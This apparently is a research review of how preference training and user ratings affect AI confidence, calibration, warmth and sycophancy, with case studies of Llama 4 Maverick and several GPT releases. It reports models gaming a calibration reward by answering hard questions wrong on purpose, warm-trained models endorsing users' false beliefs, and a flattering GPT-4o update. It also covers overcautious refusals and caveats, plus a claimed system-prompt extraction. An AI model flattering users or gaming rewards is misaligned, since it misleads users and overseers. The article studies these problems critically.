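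- In PPO-C, they leave the reward model alone and adjust its scores. They remove the stated confidence from an answer, score what remains, and compare the result with a running average of recent scores. The adjusted score is r + 2(r − average)(s − 0.5), where r is the score without the confidence statement and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.

If the average score under PPO-C is 2, an answer that scores 3 receives 3.8 points when the model states 90% confidence and 2.4 when it states 20%. An answer that scores 1 receives 0.2 points at 90% confidence and 1.6 at 20%. High confidence therefore raises the reward only when the answer is better than average.

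The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA when the model answered without writing out its reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, measured over groups of answers with similar confidence. The last column gives the chance that a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Telling right from wrong |
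|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 72% | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary preference training | 76% | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary training with some requests for confidence | 77% | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 77% | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77% | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Both methods generally reduced calibration error across the six datasets, with almost no loss of accuracy. Scores on two tests of general conversation and problem-solving also stayed close to those from ordinary training. But stated confidence was hardly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that stated 77% confidence in every answer would be well calibrated on this test, but its users wouldn't know which answers to check.

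Leng and colleagues describe ordinary preference training as harmful to calibration, but their results for Llama are more mixed, with calibration error falling in 9 of 12 comparisons. A model that is always overconfident becomes better calibrated if its accuracy rises, even if its stated confidence doesn't fall. For such a model, average stated confidence equals accuracy plus calibration error. On CommonsenseQA, this sum was about 93% before training and 94% after.

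The middle row of the table is better evidence that the reward model caused overconfidence. In that version, the researchers asked for a confidence rating in a quarter of the single-turn training prompts, so the unmodified reward model scored those ratings directly. By the same calculation, training raised average confidence to nearly 100%. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it rose from about 87% to 99%, although only 44% of the answers were correct.

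PPO-M treats the preferred answer as the one that deserves confidence, and PPO-C does the same for any answer with an above-average score. Neither method uses the correct answers, so if raters prefer a wrong answer, both teach the model to be confident in it. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on human feedback can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to people, which would make these errors harder to catch.

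### Rewarding honest confidence

If developers know the correct answers, they can reward honest confidence directly. Damani and colleagues had a model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, then trained it with this reward:

reward = C − (q − C)², where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probability forecasts. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. A model that claims certainty earns 0.2 points on average, while one that states 60% earns 0.36, the most any stated confidence can earn. In general, a model that states its true probability p of being right earns p² on average, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

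The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Reward in training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
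| Correctness and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. It also raised, from 0.50 to 0.69, the chance that a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one. The improvement was smaller on the other datasets, where calibration error remained large at 0.21.

When the model was rewarded only for correctness, its calibration error and accuracy added up to about 100% on both sets of questions, so its stated confidence was close to 100% almost every time. No rater had shown a preference for confident wording, and training had not required the model to state its confidence. Overconfidence in a released model therefore does not by itself show that raters or reward models caused it.

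Some penalties encourage models to make deliberate mistakes. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, analyse a reward of 1 + ln(q) for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right earns about −0.07 points on average, which is less than the roughly 0 points for a deliberately wrong answer given with almost no confidence. At 90% certainty, an honest answer earns about 0.57 points. A model could therefore learn to answer easy questions properly and get difficult ones wrong on purpose. Tan and colleagues report that this happens on practical datasets, but not with rewards that meet their conditions, such as the one Damani and colleagues used.

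*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a similar reward by considering users with different tolerances for risk. Some users want an answer only if it is very likely to be right, while others welcome a guess. Averaging the reward over users spread evenly across this range again gives correctness plus a Brier term. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence that a model states during its reasoning.

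These methods base the reward on the numerical confidence a model attaches to its answers to questions with known solutions. Most requests for advice have no known solution, and users more often see confidence expressed in words than in numbers. Later training with a reward model that penalises doubt could also remove some of the honesty about confidence that these methods produce.

### Distress after training

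Far less research measures emotional tone before and after training. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) studied expressions of distress, the closest thing to an anxious tone in this literature. They gave models impossible number puzzles and other questions, rejected each answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4 score the replies for frustration from 0 to 10. After eight turns, more than 70% of conversations with the largest version of Google's Gemma 3 contained strong negative emotion (a score of at least 5). The figure was below 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

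To find out where the distress came from, the researchers had three models and their base versions, which had learned only to predict text, continue the same partly written replies. When the opening was still neutral, the finished Gemma model introduced strong distress in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base version. The finished Qwen and OLMo models never did. Across the tests, later training increased the distress in Gemma's responses and reduced it in those of the other two.

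If raters dislike anxious answers, preference training should make models calmer. Qwen and OLMo did become calmer after later training, but that training also included imitation of written examples, and the researchers could not tell which stage made the difference in any of the models. Gemma's distress increased, so this later training doesn't always remove it.

Soligo and colleagues then tested preference training by itself. They paired 280 of Gemma's distressed replies to impossible puzzles with calm replies to the same puzzles, and used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the model to prefer the calm ones. DPO learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. The share of replies with strong distress fell from 35% to 0.3%, and distress also fell on questions unlike the puzzles. Scores for mathematics, reasoning and emotional understanding did not fall.

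The puzzles had no solution, so correctness could not explain why one reply in a pair was better. A few hundred preferences about tone changed how the model wrote in general, but training it to imitate 650 calm replies did not reduce its distress. Imitation experiments may therefore not predict the effects of preference training.

### Whether training for warmth costs accuracy

The best-known experiments on warmth train models by imitation. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the meaning the same. They then trained five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the warm replies, which included empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings.

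The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. On questions without added personal details, their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely to endorse false beliefs.

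The researchers checked several other explanations. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length still left a gap of 7 points. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. Most importantly, the researchers trained three of the larger models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'.

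In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argued in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that much of this harm comes from the training conversations and not from warmth. They were replying to Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, which tested cold training on only two models. Shi and colleagues built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and made three versions of it. The "no-tone" version kept ChatGPT's original replies, the warm version used the earlier study's instructions, and the adaptive version matched the tone to the request, being direct about code, firm about false claims and warm about personal troubles.

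They trained three models with about 8 billion parameters on each version. The table shows the three models' average scores on the tests closest to those in the original study. The honesty test, MASK, uses prompts that pressure the model to contradict what it otherwise treats as true, for example by asking for an article that calls the Moon landing a hoax.

| Test | Before training | No-tone | Warm | Adaptive |
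|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 56% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 64% | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 50% | 46% | 55% | 70% |

Training on ordinary replies lowered scores on the three knowledge tests about as much as training on warm ones, so warmth can't explain most of the drop in these models. Shi and colleagues suggest that long, varied conversations prepare a model poorly for short factual questions. The ordinary replies may also have been worse training data because, unlike the warm and adaptive ones, they had not been rewritten by a model.

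A second experiment in the same paper is less favourable to warmth. The researchers built a smaller training set from tasks similar to their tests, again with warm and adaptive versions. Warm training now did little damage on most factual tests, which supports their explanation. But it lowered honesty under pressure in all three models, from an average of 50% to 35%, while adaptive training left the average at 52%. The test has only 125 questions, so chance could account for some of the smaller declines, though probably not for Llama's fall from 50% to 27%. The experiment had no version with an ordinary tone, so it can't distinguish the harm done by warmth from the benefit of training a model to be firm.

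The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Shi and colleagues accept that tone matters, and Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warm reduces its accuracy. They disagree about what caused most of the extra errors, but both could be right about the models they studied. Llama 8B is the only model in both studies, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not give it cold training. Small models may lose accuracy after almost any training of this kind, whereas the larger ones stayed accurate after cold training but not after warm training.

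The reply also does little to challenge the finding on false beliefs. To test sycophancy, Shi and colleagues gave models a profile of the user and had them choose between opinions on philosophy, politics and language research. The models sided with the user more than 90% of the time before any training, so warmth had little room to increase agreement. The reply does not repeat the test in which a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question, where warm models had done especially badly. Researchers could settle the dispute by training the larger models on neutral, warm and cold replies, all rewritten by the same model, and comparing their answers to users with false beliefs.

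### Imitating warmth and being rewarded for it

In both studies, the main experiments trained models to imitate warm answers. Every example in the warm version was warm, and the training did not penalise wrong answers in other situations. Preference training that happens to favour warmth instead scores answers the model generates itself, and it usually rewards correctness too. An answer that is both warm and correct scores best, if the model can produce one. Favouring warmth reduces accuracy when a correct answer is hard to make warm, as when the user is sad and mistaken, and the reward model scores comfort above correction.

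Shi and colleagues came closer to this situation in a preliminary experiment that rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for empathy. The reward was based on a judge model's scores for its replies to people describing their feelings, with smaller adjustments for length and general quality. The average empathy score on a set of counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Accuracy on trivia fell from 35% to 29% and honesty under pressure from 26% to 20%, while mathematics was unchanged and medical knowledge improved slightly. The researchers instructed the model not to add emotional language during these tests, which could have hidden some of the effect.

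This was a single run with one small model, and the reward deliberately targeted empathy. The judge had no correct answers to check replies against. Ordinary preference data would give warmth a smaller bonus and correctness a larger one. A closer test would be to train two copies of a model on the same preference data, with the bonus for warmth removed from one copy's reward model, and compare how often each corrects a user who is wrong.

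## Released chatbots whose tone was shaped by user ratings

Companies train chatbots on user ratings at a far larger scale than any of these experiments. The cases below show what happened in real products. They can suggest a cause but can't isolate it, because companies usually change several things in one release and publish little about each.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for download on 5 April 2025, but visitors to Chatbot Arena were voting on a different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta's announcement, which Willison also quotes, attributed the model's advertised score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". According to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the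 site did not specifically forbid customised versions. It then changed its policy, published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests and added the downloadable version. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the downloadable version ranked 32nd.

Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions by giving the downloadable model the same requests as in the published contests. They had a language model judge which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. They then used the strength measure they had applied to votes to calculate how consistently each trait distinguishes the experimental version from the downloadable one.

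| The experimental version... | Strength |
|---|---|
| is longer | +0.97 |
| uses more bold and italic text | +0.96 |
| has a more enthusiastic tone | +0.95 |
| engages more actively with the user | +0.95 |
| uses more personal pronouns | +0.94 |
| admits its limits or uncertainty more | −0.03 |
| has a more avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| uses more formal language | −0.37 |

A strength of 0.95 means the experimental version gave the more enthusiastic answer in at least 95% of pairs. It doesn't show how much more enthusiastic those answers were, since slight differences would produce the same figure as large ones. The two versions hardly differed in how often they expressed doubt.

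Meta seems to have tuned the experimental version to appeal to voters. Its answers were much longer and much more heavily formatted, and length and formatting were the traits most strongly associated with winning in the votes that Findeis and colleagues had analysed. It was also more cheerful, and it dropped in the ranking once Arena controlled for style and sentiment.

None of this shows how Meta produced the difference. Meta described the version as optimised for conversation, which could mean training on human choices, imitating examples of lively chat or adding hidden instructions. The ranking also doesn't show that enthusiasm won the votes. Longer answers may contain more useful information, and enthusiasm was not among the five traits most associated with winning in the earlier data. Researchers could test the effect of enthusiasm more directly by rewriting the published answers in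 a neutral tone and asking people to vote again.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI was training on users' choices well before the update it withdrew in April 2025. According to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced by Low (2025), in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI used their choices to train GPT-4o. People who worked on the model told the newspaper that early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Yet one version did far better than expected when OpenAI entered it anonymously on Chatbot Arena. This could be because training mainly improved the manner of the answers, though the model may also have become better at everyday tasks that the internal tests didn't cover. Some employees warned that relying too heavily on such ratings could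 make the model unsafe.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company already used signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its published rules, and whether users like them. A thumbs-up rates a single answer rather than comparing two, and it comes only from users who choose to click.

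OpenAI says user feedback is often a useful signal, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data. In OpenAI's early assessment, the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

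Adding a signal can have this effect even if the existing one stays the same. As a hypothetical example, suppose the main signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer, while user ratings add 2. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, flattery lowers the total by 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it raises the total by 0.2, and training starts to encourage flattery. Even a small bonus can then change a model's behavior considerably, as shown in the earlier calculations. OpenAI did not give the actual weights.

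Before release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations found no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Their hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks included no evaluation for it. The company launched the update because of the positive user results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

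The user test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of rating as the training. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, patterns of use, and users' choices between answers. A model trained to get more thumbs-up ratings should do well on the test whether or not its answers have improved. Ziegler and colleagues had warned of essentially this problem in 2019.

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had judged the model's behaviour unacceptable and changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. The earlier system prompt may also have contributed to the problem. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted that prompt and found the instruction to "match the user's vibe". New instructions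 can suppress a habit that came from training, so the Sunday change doesn't show whether training or the earlier prompt caused the behaviour.

### Agreement was the main fault

OpenAI said the faulty model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Most of these are forms of agreement, and a model can encourage someone's anger without being warm.

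In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither this statement nor the company's later one separates the effect of friendly wording from that of agreement. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, taking the user's side raised quality ratings, while a friendlier style had no significant effect. Agreement is therefore the likelier reason for users' extra approval of GPT-4o's answers, and the case is better evidence that user ratings can encourage sycophancy than that they can encourage warmth.

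### Changes in warmth after complaints

OpenAI described GPT-5, released in August 2025, as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. Many users found it cold, and the Journal reports that their anger led the company to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI also made GPT-5 friendlier. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, the new version would say "good question" and "great start" more often, and internal tests found no increase in flattery. That result depends on whether the tests counted undeserved praise, such as saying "good question" regardless of the question.

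In November, OpenAI released *GPT‑5.1* (2025), which was warmer by default because, the company said, users wanted a model that was enjoyable to talk to. One of its sample conversations shows how a change in warmth can also change a claim. A user who spilled coffee before a meeting asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5's reply is sympathetic and says that "most people probably didn't think that". GPT-5.1 Thinking answers "no, they didn't" and adds that colleagues probably respected the user for carrying on. Neither model had evidence of what the colleagues thought, but the newer one dropped the hedge from its main claim. A rater who preferred its reply might have liked the warmth, the certainty or the more flattering account of the colleagues' reaction.

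When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI (2026) said that feedback from users who preferred the older model's warmth had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI described these users as a subset of paying subscribers, and they had asked for the model back, so their tastes may not have been typical. By January 2026, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day, although OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. Other people complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. One would expect such a split from Caoui's estimates, which suggest that nearly half of users prefer a neutral answer to a positive one on an average request.

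OpenAI has also let users choose ChatGPT's tone. GPT-5.1 offered preset styles such as Friendly, Professional and Efficient. In December 2025, OpenAI added separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm and emojis, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. These settings reduce the need for one tone to suit everyone, though many people probably never change the default.

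### Fewer caveats and less reassurance

The next adjustment went partly in the opposite direction. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (March 2026), OpenAI said it was responding to complaints that the previous version was overcautious, preachy and sometimes "cringe". It said the new model would refuse less often, give fewer unnecessary caveats and use fewer phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." The reply about the spilled coffee, showcased four months earlier, had ended with similar wording, "Take a breath. You're good."

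The sample conversations suggest that OpenAI reduced reassurance without removing it. When a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, the older model's answer began with "you're not broken, and it's not just you". The newer model's answer left this out but still described the difficulty as usually "Not a personal failure."

OpenAI reports that the same release also made fewer factual errors. On difficult questions in fields such as medicine and law, false or invented statements fell by 26.8% when the model could search the web and by 19.7% when it couldn't. Cutting caveats therefore did not increase errors overall, although other changes could have hidden a small increase from the cuts. Many of the caveats concerned safety or morality. For example, the older model began a reply about archery with a long explanation of what it wouldn't calculate. OpenAI also said it had reduced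 "overly declarative phrasing", so it was not simply making the model sound more certain.

A lower error rate doesn't show that the remaining hedges are on the answers more likely to be wrong, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't compare the accuracy of hedged and unhedged answers.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), published in May, promised shorter answers, less formatting and fewer "gratuitous emojis" while keeping the model's warmth. Chatbot Arena's voters favor long, heavily formatted answers, so the company does not appear to have been following such votes mechanically. Mirchandani (2026) reports in *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to* that the company made the model more conversational again in June.

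Findeis and colleagues compared successive Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT models on 500 requests and found that ChatGPT's personality had been the least stable. But the models of all three companies had come to compliment the user to a similar degree.

OpenAI's announcements attribute many of these changes to "feedback" without identifying any rating used in training. This could mean thumbs-up data, choices between answers, surveys or complaints on Reddit. A company can respond to complaints by writing new instructions or example answers, neither of which would mean that a reward model had learned to favour warmth.

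Some evidence suggests that ratings remained important. The Journal reports that in December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to make "better use of user signals" and set a goal of topping the Chatbot Arena ranking. The company said it had already adjusted its training to keep such feedback from becoming too influential. A spokeswoman said that balancing the feedback with expert review and testing let OpenAI improve ChatGPT's warmth without making it too agreeable.

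### A reward for playfulness that spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a much clearer account of how one reward affected a model's style. After GPT-5.1's launch, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, mostly in playful metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality instructed to be enthusiastic and playful. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", which makes the word about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

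The researchers then compared the model's answers to the same task during training, some with goblins or gremlins and some without. A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. The answers were not strictly matched to differ only in the creatures, so an answer with a goblin may also have been more playful in other ways, which the reward was supposed to favour.

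OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion when the instructions were absent. Some of the model's answers also ended up among the examples that later models were trained to imitate. GPT-5.5 never included the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than its predecessor because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

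The source was a reward OpenAI had designed for a particular personality, not users voting for goblins. The company does not say whether that reward came from a judge model, human choices or something else. The case is still relevant to ratings of tone because it suggests that a preference rewarded in one setting can spread to others. Rewarding extra warmth for people who choose the Friendly style could also make the default style warmer. If developers reuse the resulting answers as training examples, the change could last after they remove the reward.

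### What the developers' accounts leave out

People often noticed these changes before the companies' measurements showed a problem. Users spotted the difference between the two Mavericks, expert testers sensed something wrong with GPT-4o, and users and employees reported the goblins. Ratings may not have revealed such problems because they record a reaction to only one or two answers at a time, and a compliment or a goblin that is charming at first can become irritating over many conversations.

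These cases became public because someone complained or because OpenAI wanted to advertise an improvement. An update in which user ratings improved a model's tone without side effects would attract little attention, so the cases can't show how often such ratings do harm.

OpenAI's accounts of these updates also leave out the instructions given to paid raters, which could help explain a preference for warmth. The accounts don't show how much warmth, anxiety or hedging changes the scores from OpenAI's reward models when the claims stay the same.

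The goblin investigation shows that OpenAI can make a similar measurement for a single word. OpenAI could publish the same kind of result for condolences or "I'm not sure".
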